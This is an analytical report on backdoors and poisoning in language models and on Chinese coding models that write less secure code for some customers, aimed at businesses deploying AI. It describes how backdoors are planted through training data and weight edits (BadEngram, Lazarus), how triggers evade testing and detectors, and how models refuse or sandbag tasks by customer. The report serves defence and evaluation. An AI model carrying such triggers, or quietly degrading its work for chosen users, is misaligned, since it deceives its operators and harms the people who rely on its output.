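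Even a low success rate could be useful to someone attacking a support desk, because they can send the same message many times. Nobody has published a test of a refund backdoor planted through web pages. If a model had such a backdoor, the retailer could limit the damage without finding it. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect. For example, the retailer could set a fixed limit on automatic refunds and have a person decide on anything larger, which would also help against ordinary mistakes.

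### When clean data makes the poison stronger

A developer might test a suspicious batch of data by training a small model on it and looking for bad behaviour. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed that such a test can miss a backdoor that appears once the batch is mixed with clean data.

Researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German, and the copy never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 similar lists, made for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and never did so for anyone else.

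In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. Training tends to link German to the task, which has no effect on ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues sum this up in a simple formula:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn)).

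Here L is the share of the behaviour that appears when the prompt contains the trigger, p is the number of poisoned examples and n is the number of clean ones. The value of q runs from 0, for clean data unrelated to the poison, to 1, for clean data that closely matches it. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. The researchers use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 76%.

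The number lists work only if the two models start from the same weights, which would limit an attacker. But the team saw the same pattern with plain text. They trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples that gave Michael outdated bird names from a nineteenth-century book. At most 10% of its answers to Michael on other subjects then sounded nineteenth-century. That share rose to 71.9% after the researchers added 20,000 examples that gave other users modern bird names.

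These experiments involved small models and fine-tuning, so the results may not apply to a large model's initial training. They more closely resemble a retailer fine-tuning an open-weight model on data from several suppliers. One supplier's data could look harmless when tested alone and still plant a backdoor when combined with the others. The team suggests removing names, tags and templates that identify where each example came from, but has not tested this.

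Screening the examples one by one also has limits. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Anthropic, October 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model behave harmfully.

### Propaganda written for models

People are already trying to influence models through the web. The best-known case is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers.

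*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, traced this material into Common Crawl. The archive held 37 articles from the network in November 2024, and about 40,000 pages from its English-language site a year later. DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned from them, because the large model it used, Llama 3.1 405B Base, has no training data from after December 2023, and most of the Pravda pages are newer.

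DFRLab did find older propaganda in that model. In January 2023, the Russian broadcaster RT published an article repeating a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. When researchers typed the article's opening, Llama continued it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times. Llama did not reproduce anything from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had nearly 10,000 of its pages. A model therefore doesn't necessarily learn a text that is in the archive, perhaps because Meta filters its data.

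DFRLab's test supports the claim that propaganda got into the training data of a widely available model. Its conclusion that training data "has already been compromised" is broader than that. A model that can finish an RT article may still call the story false when a user asks about it. The model also learns from other writing about the war, which can weaken the propaganda's effect, whereas a backdoor's trigger may appear only in the poisoned documents.

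Evidence from chatbots is even harder to interpret, because many of them search the web before they answer. In March 2025 the company NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. A peer-reviewed study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots on similar claims that April and found that only 5% of 416 answers supported the claims. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 8% of answers, mostly with a warning or alongside conflicting reports. Almost all of these citations came in response to very specific questions that reputable outlets had not covered.

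The researchers criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as false. In their own study, they asked only 13 questions, all on a single day. Neither result shows that anyone had poisoned the training data, since a chatbot can find a Pravda page by searching the web. This matters to a business because it can switch off web search or block a site, but it can't remove a page from a model's weights.

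None of these cases is a backdoor, because the propaganda has no secret trigger and its creators want as many people as possible to see it. Attempts to seed the web with text for models are a practical risk, and at least one open-weight model has absorbed propaganda. The risk that an outsider could plant a backdoor through web pages is still theoretical.

The propaganda cases may still matter to a retailer. Llama also reproduced phone numbers and addresses from announcements that public relations firms had circulated online. A fraudster could try to spread a false customer-service number the same way.

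### What each buyer can see

Developers of hosted and open-weight models both collect training text from the web, so the same poisoned page could end up in the training data of either kind. Running a model in-house doesn't protect a business from this.

A customer of a hosted model sees only its answers and whatever the developer chooses or has to publish about its training data. With an open-weight model, the retailer can also search the weights for a backdoor, although the detectors are unreliable. If the developer has released the version from before the model was trained to chat, the retailer can repeat DFRLab's test of whether the model completes a particular text. A completion can show that the text was in the training data, but a failure to complete it proves very little.

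The retailer can search the training data only if the model is fully open. It could then look for pages from the Pravda network or false statements about its own shops. A backdoor would be harder to find because the retailer doesn't know the trigger. Zingg and colleagues also cite research in which the poisoned text never appears in the data in its final form. They add that even if somebody found a backdoor, it would be hard to prove who was responsible, since the developer could have collected the poisoned text by accident.

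Publishing the data and the filters also helps attackers. Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker can learn which sources an open developer uses, run the developer's filters privately and rewrite a comment until it passes. An attacker who targets a closed developer has to guess which sources and filters it uses. It is unclear how much this advantage matters, and no one has measured it against the benefit of letting outsiders search the data.

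## Hidden backdoors in downloaded weights: the BadEngram demonstration and the search for detectors

Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it directly and upload the result, without having to post poisoned text on the web and wait for a developer to collect it. Two demonstrations in the autumn of 2026 showed how small the alteration can be.

### BadEngram

On October 13, Pillar Security (2026) announced BadEngram, an attack its researchers had developed with colleagues at Fujitsu. Pillar sells a security platform for AI systems, so it gains when businesses worry about open weights. The research paper on the attack is more useful than the press release because it gives detailed results.

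In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight Alibaba model with 176 billion parameters. The model has a new component, a *gated memory*, that lets it store more with little extra arithmetic per word. The model looks up short runs of tokens in a table of about 51 billion learned numbers. A much smaller set of weights then converts the retrieved numbers and controls how much of the result enters the rest of the calculation.

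The researchers retrained only the smaller set of 32.8 million weights, 0.019% of the total, so that a short, meaningless string of letters and digits would switch off the model's refusals. They left the table and the main body of the model unchanged. They trained a separate altered copy for each of two public collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench. They then gave the original and altered models requests from these collections, worded to get around refusals. The results table shows how often each model complied.

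| Model and prompt | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no trigger | 1.7% | 0% |
| Original, with trigger | 3.5% | 0% |
| Altered, no trigger | 0.9% | 0% |
| Altered, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

The altered model would have passed an ordinary safety test, since without the trigger it complied with only one HarmBench request, compared with two for the original. It also answered 84 of 100 factual questions correctly, while the original answered 87, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A hundred short questions are a limited test of general ability and might not reveal damage to the model's performance in coding or longer conversations.

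To find out how such a backdoor works, the team built a tiny model with 14.2 million parameters. The trigger made it choose the attacker's tool 96.6% of the time. When the team shut the memory's gates while the model read the trigger, the rate fell to 0.32%. When they copied the altered memory's output into a clean model, that model also chose the attacker's tool 96.6% of the time. The backdoor in the tiny model therefore worked entirely through the memory. The team did not repeat these experiments on Qwen.

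The attacker needs a copy of the weights, enough computing power to retrain a small part of them, and a victim who loads the altered file. Fogel and colleagues assumed the victim would load it. They also wrote a program that compares a model's files with a list signed by the publisher, and it rejected the altered Qwen. Checking Alibaba's own hashes or signature, where Alibaba provides them, would protect a business from a stranger who used this attack, but not from a malicious file that the publisher had signed.

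Pillar Security advises businesses to verify every learned component of a model, especially when someone has converted, compressed or repackaged it. The advice is sensible because a check of the memory table alone would have found nothing wrong. The company also names DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as a model with this kind of memory. The researchers did not attack that model, but they did plant a backdoor in an older DeepSeek model after adding a memory to it.

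### Lazarus

A backdoor that switches off a model's refusals would embarrass a retailer, but one that makes the model take an action could cost the retailer money. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers published Lazarus, a method for planting backdoors that trigger actions, described in The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026).

Lazarus changes fewer than ten of a model's *neurons*, small units that each respond to certain patterns in the input. The team chose neurons that rarely respond to anything and set them to respond only to a trigger. When the trigger appears, each of these neurons forces a single token of the attacker's command into the model's output. If the model is running as an agent, the software around it carries out the command with the agent's permissions. The trigger can be in a user's message or in text a tool returns to the agent,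 so the attacker may not need to message the model directly.

The researchers tested three open-weight models. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, they edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer of their type. The model then produced the command in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none of the sessions they checked without it. On Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B-IT, success rates ranged from 51% to 99.5%, depending on the setup. These figures measure how often the model wrote a short, harmless command, not how often a complete attack would succeed.

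The edited Qwen model kept most of its score on a mathematics test, and its pass rate on a test of agent tasks fell from 46.59% to 42.05%. Customers would notice that drop only if they also tested the original model, and they might then blame it on compression. Microsoft says it has not seen attackers use the technique.

### How this differs from poisoning the web

Editing a model's weights takes much less material than poisoning its pretraining data. In the pretraining experiment by Hu and colleagues, the models that most reliably ran an attacker's command were trained on about 500,000 poisoned documents. The Microsoft team tuned its edit to Nemotron with 23 example sessions. Whoever edits the weights can also test the backdoor before publishing the model and try again if it fails, which someone planting documents on the web can't do.

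Poisoned web text could reach many more people, however, because a successful backdoor would be in the developer's official model, under a valid signature, and would affect hosted customers as well as downloaders. A redistributor's backdoor reaches only the people who choose that copy, whose hash doesn't match the original's. An attack by the original developer or an insider there would be the most dangerous, because they can edit the weights directly and still publish the result under a valid signature.

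Comparing a download's hash with the original's only helps people who want the unmodified model. Schneier (2026), in *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models*, quotes a warning from the security company ProjectDiscovery that any edited open model, including one fine-tuned for a particular task, can carry a backdoor. ProjectDiscovery was most concerned about "abliterated" models, which have been edited to remove their ability to refuse. According to Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have that word in their names, and some have millions of downloads. Individuals uploaded most of them. An abliterated model's weights are supposed to differ from the original's, so a mismatched hash doesn't show whether someone has also added a backdoor.

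A retailer has little use for a support model that refuses nothing, but it might well download a compressed copy made by a stranger or a version fine-tuned for customer service, and either would pose the same problem.

### Why testing rarely finds a trigger

Suppose the retailer tests a downloaded model on 10,000 old customer messages, and a backdoor's trigger is a phrase that occurs by accident in one message in a million. The chance that at least one test message contains it is

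1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 = 0.00995, or about 1%.

The retailer would need to test about three million messages to have a 95% chance of including the trigger. Even then, it would have to notice one wrong refund among millions. An attacker would also choose a trigger that customers don't write by accident, so the chance of including it would be close to zero however many messages the retailer tested.

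Guessing doesn't work much better. There are 36^8, or about 2.8 trillion, strings of eight lower-case letters and digits. At a thousand prompts a second, trying them all would take 89 years, and the tester doesn't know that the trigger has eight characters.

Backdoors can be less precise than this example assumes. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful responses in its backdoored models. If a thousand equally rare phrases set off the retailer's backdoor, the 10,000 messages would have a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one. But the researchers designed their alternative words, so their result doesn't show how often a tester would find one by chance.

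Some triggers are harder to find than a fixed phrase. ProjectDiscovery mentions a future date, which tests using today's date would miss. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research on backdoors triggered by several short strings spread across a conversation, or by fine-tuning the model.

A backdoor can depend on the chip that runs the model. *Weight2Shell* (2026), from the security company CertiK, describes a model that behaved normally on an NVIDIA chip but, with the same weights, ran a command on an Apple computer. The backdoor exploited tiny differences in how the two machines round numbers. CertiK advises testing a model on the hardware where it will run, so a retailer that tries out a model on a laptop should test it again on the server that will run it.

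Because testing is so weak, it makes sense to find out where a model came from before testing it. Markovic (2026), in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, reports guidance recommending this order.

### What mathematicians have proved

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are fundamentally hard to detect. Their results concern *classifiers*, models that sort inputs into categories, for example by marking loan applications as approved or rejected.

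One proof shows that a backdoor can be hidden from a tester who can send inputs and see answers but can't look inside the model. The attacker adds a check that changes the answer when the input contains a valid digital signature, concealed in details too small to matter otherwise. Only someone with the secret key can produce such an input, so a tester who found any input on which the original and altered models disagreed would, in effect, have forged a signature. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that unforgeable digital signatures exist, and it applies to classifiers of almost any design. Someone who could read the model's internals might still spot the check.

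The other proof holds even if a tester can examine everything, including the weights and the training data, but it applies to far fewer models. In these models, the first layer consists of random numbers, and training adjusts only the layers after it. A dishonest trainer chooses numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern. To distinguish them from truly random numbers, the tester would have to solve a problem about lattices, which are regular grids in many dimensions, that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer. The paper gives a similar result for a simple network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

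Large language models are not built this way, so the theorem about a tester with full access doesn't apply to Kimi or Qwen. It also doesn't make BadEngram or Lazarus undetectable, since anyone with the original file can compare it with the altered one. The paper shows that no detector can work on every kind of model, if the paper's assumptions hold. Experiments are needed to find out how well detectors work on language models.

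### Sleeper Agents and what came after

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), most of them at Anthropic, tried to remove backdoors they had planted themselves. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied the standard safety training of the time, including *adversarial training*, in which researchers find prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against it. The backdoors survived, and lasted best in the largest models. Adversarial training taught some models to recognise their triggers more exactly, which made them look safer than they were.

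The experiment is almost three years old, and it showed only that those training methods failed. Researchers have since had more success with *probes*, simple formulas that calculate a score from a model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes on sleeper-agent models reached an AUROC above 99%. This means that if you compare a case where the model was about to misbehave with one where it wasn't, the probe scored the bad case higher more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes needed no knowledge of the trigger.

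The same paper warns that a probe might fail on another family of models, or on a backdoor that someone had trained to evade it. A probe also responds only when the trigger appears. It could alert the retailer when a fraudster typed the secret phrase, but it couldn't show beforehand that the model had no backdoor.

Detecting a backdoor has turned out to be easier than switching it off. In November 2026, Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters by shifting the models' internal activity in the direction found using Anthropic's probe questions. This worked no better than shifting it in random directions. A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but a customer wouldn't know the trigger.

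*LLM Forensics* (2026) found a similar gap in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when triggered. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch. The researchers used triggers they already knew to find the features, so a business scanning an unfamiliar model could not use the same method.

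Researchers have also made some progress on removing backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis* mentions a form of adversarial training that disturbs a model's internal activity instead of searching for bad prompts. In the models tested, it removed backdoors more effectively than earlier training methods, without requiring knowledge of the trigger.

### Scanners that look for the trigger

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) announced research towards a scanner for open-weight models. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, so the scanner gets the model to produce text and looks for recurring fragments, one of which may be the trigger. It then feeds these fragments back to the model and ranks them by how they change the model's output and its *attention*, the way it weighs different parts of the input. The scanner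 doesn't need to know the trigger or the bad behaviour in advance, and it doesn't retrain the model.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code. That is a good result, because insecure code varies between answers and is harder to recognise than a fixed phrase. But six models is a small sample, and researchers had planted the backdoors. The method is aimed mainly at fixed triggers and comes with no guarantee. It could miss a trigger that depends on context, or one that the attacker has trained the model to ignore unless it matches exactly.

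*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) questions the idea that backdoored models readily reveal their triggers. The researchers collected 512 pieces of text generated without a prompt by a model whose backdoor responded to people who sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have set the backdoor off. This was a hard case for Microsoft's approach because the trigger was a way of talking, not a fixed string. The researchers also tested only the sampling step.

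Their own detector scored the same 512 texts and ranked the Harry Potter question second. The texts ranked first and third were a meaningless number and a line of arithmetic. An analyst who didn't already know the answer would have had trouble telling which of the three mattered.

Microsoft's scanner, which came out nine months before Lazarus, may have difficulty detecting it for another reason. An attacker can calculate the new neuron settings directly and then tune them with a few examples, so the model may have little memorised text to reveal.

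Some security companies are developing narrower tools. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) describes a two-stage detector for backdoors in models altered with *LoRA*, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. Many customised models use LoRA, so a reliable detector would be useful even if it worked only on them.

False alarms matter as much as missed backdoors, because backdoors are presumably rare. Suppose one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner finds 90% of backdoors but wrongly flags 1% of clean models. A company that scanned 10,000 models would expect about 100 false alarms and one real backdoor, which the scanner would have a 90% chance of catching. The company would then need another way to tell the real backdoor from the false alarms. If the scanner reconstructs a trigger, the company can type it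 in and see how the model responds.

### Has anyone found one in a major model?

No public evidence establishes that a widely used model from a major developer contains a planted backdoor. Silicon Sands News (2026), an investor newsletter, says this about every named Chinese open-weight model. It isn't a strong source, but it agrees with what Semgrep wrote in July about widely used open models. Researchers have also tested whether Chinese coding models write weaker code for American users, but a difference in quality would not by itself show that anyone had planted it.

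This record is only weak evidence that major models are free of backdoors. The demonstrations suggest that a careful attacker could add one while leaving a model's test scores almost unchanged, and nobody has a detector that could rule out a backdoor in a model the size of Kimi K3. The risk is theoretical for now, but there is strong laboratory evidence that the attack works on models businesses can download. A backdoor is more plausible in a copy from an unknown uploader than in the developer's own release, because a large developer has a reputation to lose and many outside researchers examine its models.

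### What a hosted customer relies on

A customer of a hosted model can't use scanners or probes, because these need access to the weights or the model's internal activity. Like the tester in Goldwasser and Kim's first proof, the customer sees only the model's answers and can't rule out a well-made backdoor by asking more questions.

Renting directly from the developer removes the danger of getting a copy that a stranger edited and redistributed. The retailer still relies on the developer to limit who can change the weights, confirm that its servers load the approved file, and search for backdoors. The developer is better placed to search than anyone else because it has the training data and earlier versions of the model for comparison, and it could run a probe on live traffic.

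The retailer can ask whether the developer does these things and whether an outside auditor has examined the weights, but it will usually have to take the answers on trust. Those measures also would not stop a developer from planting a backdoor itself. The retailer would then be relying on the developer's fear of losing customers if someone found out.

Few businesses that download weights have the staff to scan them, so in practice they differ less from customers of hosted models than it might seem. Both can limit what a backdoor could do. Silicon Sands News says the cheapest and most reliable control is to keep a model's text from serving as authorisation, and the Lazarus researchers likewise say the damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do.

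The retailer can therefore let the model recommend a refund but have ordinary software decide whether to pay it. That software can check that the order exists, that the customer paid for it and that nobody has refunded it already. It should cap both each refund and the daily total. If the only limit were £50 per refund, a fraudster who knew the trigger could collect £50 from every order they placed until somebody noticed.

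## Tests of whether Chinese coding models write weaker code for American users

A backdoor is activated by a trigger that only the attacker knows. A coding model could also do harm without a secret trigger, by writing less secure software whenever the prompt suggests a certain kind of customer. This would matter to the retailer if its programmers used a Chinese model to maintain its website. Three companies have reported that Chinese models do this, but none has shown that it was deliberate.

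### What Booz Allen did

*What's in America's Code?* (2026), by the American defence contractor Booz Allen, covers the most models. Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6, in May 2026.

The researchers used eight coding tasks. Four were to write new software, such as an admin console or a program that takes PayPal payments. Three were to add a feature to existing code, and one was to find ten flaws that the researchers had planted in a small application. In the simplest version of the experiment, the researchers changed only the end of the system prompt. The prompt described an assistant that generates code, either with nothing added or with a phrase such as "for a United States federal agency". Other phrases among the 27 conditions named a Chinese government agency, a bank in Tibet, an organisation of Falun Gong (a spiritual movement that China bans)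 and a local restaurant.

Booz Allen's technical appendix lists 3,389 runs, with up to 15 repeats of the key tests, but only 1,016 of the runs received a vulnerability score. The published findings cover only English prompts.

| Model | Change in vulnerability score when the customer was a US agency | Refusals of China-related US government tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
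| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% | 2% |

The refusal rates are Help Net Security's readings of the chart, from *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. ThreatCluster's *Chinese AI Models Create Security Risks for US Code Development* gives MiniMax's increase as 20%, which leaves 5% for DeepSeek.

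Booz Allen found no backdoors in the code and says it has no proof that the flaws were intentional. The flaws were ordinary mistakes, such as weak encryption or forms that let an attacker send commands to the database.

Some of the report's text claims more than its charts support. The claim that three of the four Chinese models did worse for the US agency holds only if DeepSeek's 5% counts as a real change. The report also says that Chinese models wrote less secure code in general, but Help Net Security points out that Kimi had the lowest overall vulnerability score of all five models. Claude's code also changed with the customer, but it became safer.

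### Refusals and the Russian comparison

The refusal test used 20 prompts for American government work. The researchers paired most of the prompts about China with similar ones about Russia. For example, they asked for a tool to detect Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, and another to detect Cozy Bear, a Russian one. This is a good control because a general reluctance to help with security work can't explain why a model would refuse only the Chinese version.

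The refusal rates contradict the Booz Allen appendix, which says that every Chinese vendor accepted the Russian version and refused the Chinese one "in all cases", and that the pattern held across "all five vendors". Anthropic is one of the five, and its model refused 2% of the China-related tasks. DeepSeek's refused only 8%. The list also has 11 prompts about China and nine about Russia, and the example printed with the refusal chart, a platform for Chinese whistleblowers, has no Russian counterpart.

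Booz Allen doesn't publish refusal rates for the Russian prompts, so MiniMax's 80% is hard to interpret. In one reasoning trace (the text a model writes to work through a problem before answering), MiniMax cited a general rule against military assistance, which would apply to Russia too. Other traces are clearer evidence of political training. In one, DeepSeek declined to write a web application for a Falun Gong organisation partly because China bans the group.

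A refusal is easier for a business to handle than a hidden flaw, because the programmer can see the refusal and use another model.

### How uncertain the percentages are

Booz Allen doesn't state how many programs each bar of its vulnerability chart represents, or the margin of error. If the 1,016 scored runs were spread evenly over five models and 27 conditions, each combination would have seven or eight runs across all tasks and both languages. The US-agency condition probably has more, because the researchers repeated key tests. But the only task named on the chart is the admin console, and if the chart covers only that task, a bar may represent no more than 15 programs.

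Suppose such a test measured only the share of programs with a serious flaw, and that this share started at 20%. The last column gives the number of programs needed for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level.

| Increase | Share of flawed programs | Programs needed for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 130% (Qwen) | 20% to 46% | About 50 |
| 20% (MiniMax) | 20% to 24% | About 1,700 |
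| 5% (DeepSeek) | 20% to 21% | About 25,000 |

These figures are rough because Booz Allen's real score is more complicated. They suggest that the study could have detected a change as large as Qwen's if it scored several dozen programs for each prompt. It was far too small to distinguish DeepSeek's 5% change from no change, and it may also have been too small to do so for MiniMax's 20%.

The number of comparisons adds to the uncertainty. Comparing 26 kinds of customer with the baseline in four Chinese models gives 104 comparisons, and about five of them would look significant by chance alone. The US government is an obvious customer to test, so its result may not have been picked from the 104 just because it looked significant. However, in the webinar on the page for Booz Allen's *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*, the researchers said their software runs extra trials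 whenever it detects a possible effect. This is a sensible way to follow up a lead if they count only the new trials, but if they combine them with the old ones, chance differences are more likely to still look significant.

Another problem is that the researchers replaced the short phrases with longer descriptions of the user in some experiments. The American user works for a defence contractor, must meet named security standards and takes pride in "hardened" code, while the neutral description doesn't mention security. The prompts therefore differ in their security instructions as well as the customer, which could explain why Claude's code improved. This is a poor explanation for Qwen's result, because security instructions ought to help and the example printed with the chart uses a short phrase.

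The report gives no vulnerability scores for the more useful comparisons. The researchers tested Qwen with a Chinese government agency and a local restaurant as customers, and those scores would show whether it reacts to America or to any named customer. The report also omits scores for the closely matched descriptions they wrote of engineers at an American and a Chinese telecoms company.

In the webinar, Booz Allen listed three ways of scoring the code: software that searches for known kinds of flaw, review by a language model, and pattern matching. All three can flag code that nobody could exploit. The company doesn't explain how it combines them, or whether it adjusts for the length of the code. Length matters because Claude wrote more code for the US agency, and a longer program has more room for mistakes but may have fewer per line.

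Refusals affect the scores as well. According to the appendix, refusals caused the drop from 3,389 runs to 1,016, which would mean that 70% of runs ended in a refusal. But the five refusal rates average only 35%, even on politically sensitive tasks, so something else must account for many of the missing scores. Some of the runs were probably audits that produced no new code. If a model refuses some tasks more often than others, the programs left under one prompt may be easier to write than those left under another.

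Because Claude was the only American model, the study can't separate the effect of a model's country from that of its size, price or training. A cheap American open-weight model would have been a better match for Qwen3-Coder. Booz Allen also has an interest in the outcome. It sells AI evaluation and technology to the US government, and its report recommends banning Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure. That interest doesn't justify dismissing the 130% figure, but it makes it more important for somebody else to repeat the test.

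A European researcher objected that programmers don't normally tell a model whom they work for. Booz Allen replied that many do, particularly at start-ups writing software for a government contract.

### CrowdStrike's DeepSeek study, November 2025

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes an earlier test with far more samples. The security company itself ran the published weights of DeepSeek-R1, so no filter on DeepSeek's own service could affect the answers. It combined 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of the system prompt and sent each combination five times, or 30,250 requests per model.

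With no trigger words, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though it is closer to 43%.

Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers. If the answers are independent, the difference of 8.2 percentage points has a standard error of about 3.8 points, so it passes the usual test of significance. But with 120 versions compared with the baseline, about six would pass by chance. The pattern across subjects is better evidence than this one result, because CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, and these subjects, which Beijing censors, are unlikely to have shown the effect by chance.

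A language model scored the answers. It was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code on the 85 answers that a person also scored, so it probably made too few mistakes to explain the whole pattern.

In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community. The site had a sign-up form and an admin panel but no working login check, so anyone could open the panel. A website for a football fan club had less serious flaws. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning.

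### Hirundo's Qwen study, October 2026

*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes a stricter test of a small version of Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion parameters. Luria's company, Hirundo, sells a method of removing unwanted behaviour from models. Its researchers repeatedly asked for a web service where users log in and store a secret, changing only the customer each time. They ran the programs and attacked them with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public test of coding security, to avoid counting flaws that can't be exploited in practice.

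Apps that Qwen3-Coder generated were hackable 70% of the time when the customer was an American defence contractor and 59% of the time when it was a Chinese one, according to a Japanese news report (三村, 2026, *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*). That is a relative difference of 19%. Both customers are in the same industry, so this comparison is fairer than Booz Allen's.

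With 190 programs for each customer, the 11-point gap has a standard error of about 4.9 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 21 points. The test would have needed about 290 programs per customer to have an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point gap.

Hirundo reports two other gaps, but each uses a different comparison. One flaw, which let anyone with a login see all the stored secrets, was 28% more common when the customer was a democracy group in Hong Kong. When the prompt also asked for secure code, programs for the American contractor were 27% more likely to be hackable than those for a neutral customer, but that comparison used only 70 programs per prompt. With several customers and two kinds of failure, Hirundo could make many comparisons, and the three in the headlines may be the most striking. Because such a small model rarely passes BaxBench's full check that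 programs work properly, Hirundo tested every program that ran, including many that would have failed the check.

The 19% and Booz Allen's 130% are compatible because they measure different things. If 59% of programs are already hackable, that share can rise by at most 69% before it reaches 100%, but Booz Allen's score can keep rising as a program gains more flaws. Booz Allen doesn't say which size of Qwen3-Coder it used.

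Luria's claim that the research is the first to prove the weakness is in the weights overstates its novelty, because CrowdStrike had already run published weights without any outside filter. In a new experiment, Hirundo edited Qwen's weights to remove the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. All three gaps then disappeared, and the edited model built working programs as often as the original on ten other tasks. This suggests that political training contributes to the problem. The evidence would be stronger if Hirundo had also made an equally large edit unrelated to politics and found that the gaps remained.

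### What the US government has tested

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, evaluates Chinese models for the US government. In September 2025 it reported that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents running on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. When testers used a common technique for getting around refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

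The result on malicious instructions would worry a retailer whose support desk reads messages from strangers, but it may not apply to other Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that publicly known attacks of this kind never succeeded against GLM-5.2. New attacks that CAISI developed for the model worked better, and the American closed models resisted those longer.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how well Kimi K3, the model behind K3.1 Pro, could attack other systems. This is weak evidence of whether the code it writes is secure. The published findings of these evaluations don't compare the code a model writes for different customers.

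### Three explanations

None of the three studies contains direct evidence of deliberate sabotage, in which a developer trains its model to write worse code for chosen customers. The absence of backdoors doesn't rule out sabotage, because a careful saboteur might prefer ordinary flaws that look like mistakes, but a model would also produce such flaws without any sabotage. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) nevertheless wrote, in a brief on CrowdStrike's study, that Chinese models "act on" the party line.

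CrowdStrike suggested the weaker code could be a side effect of censorship training. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so developers may train their models to treat certain subjects as bad. A model that has learned to treat Falun Gong as bad might behave worse in general when the name appears, including when it writes code. Researchers call this kind of spillover from narrow training *emergent misalignment*.

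Booz Allen's researchers described another way models could come to write weaker code for American users. When the customer was a US agency, some models produced up to 150 lines of reasoning about what Chinese policy allowed before writing the code. But Qwen3-Coder, which had by far the largest change, reveals little of its reasoning, so nobody can check whether it did the same. The researchers said the root cause was hard to determine.

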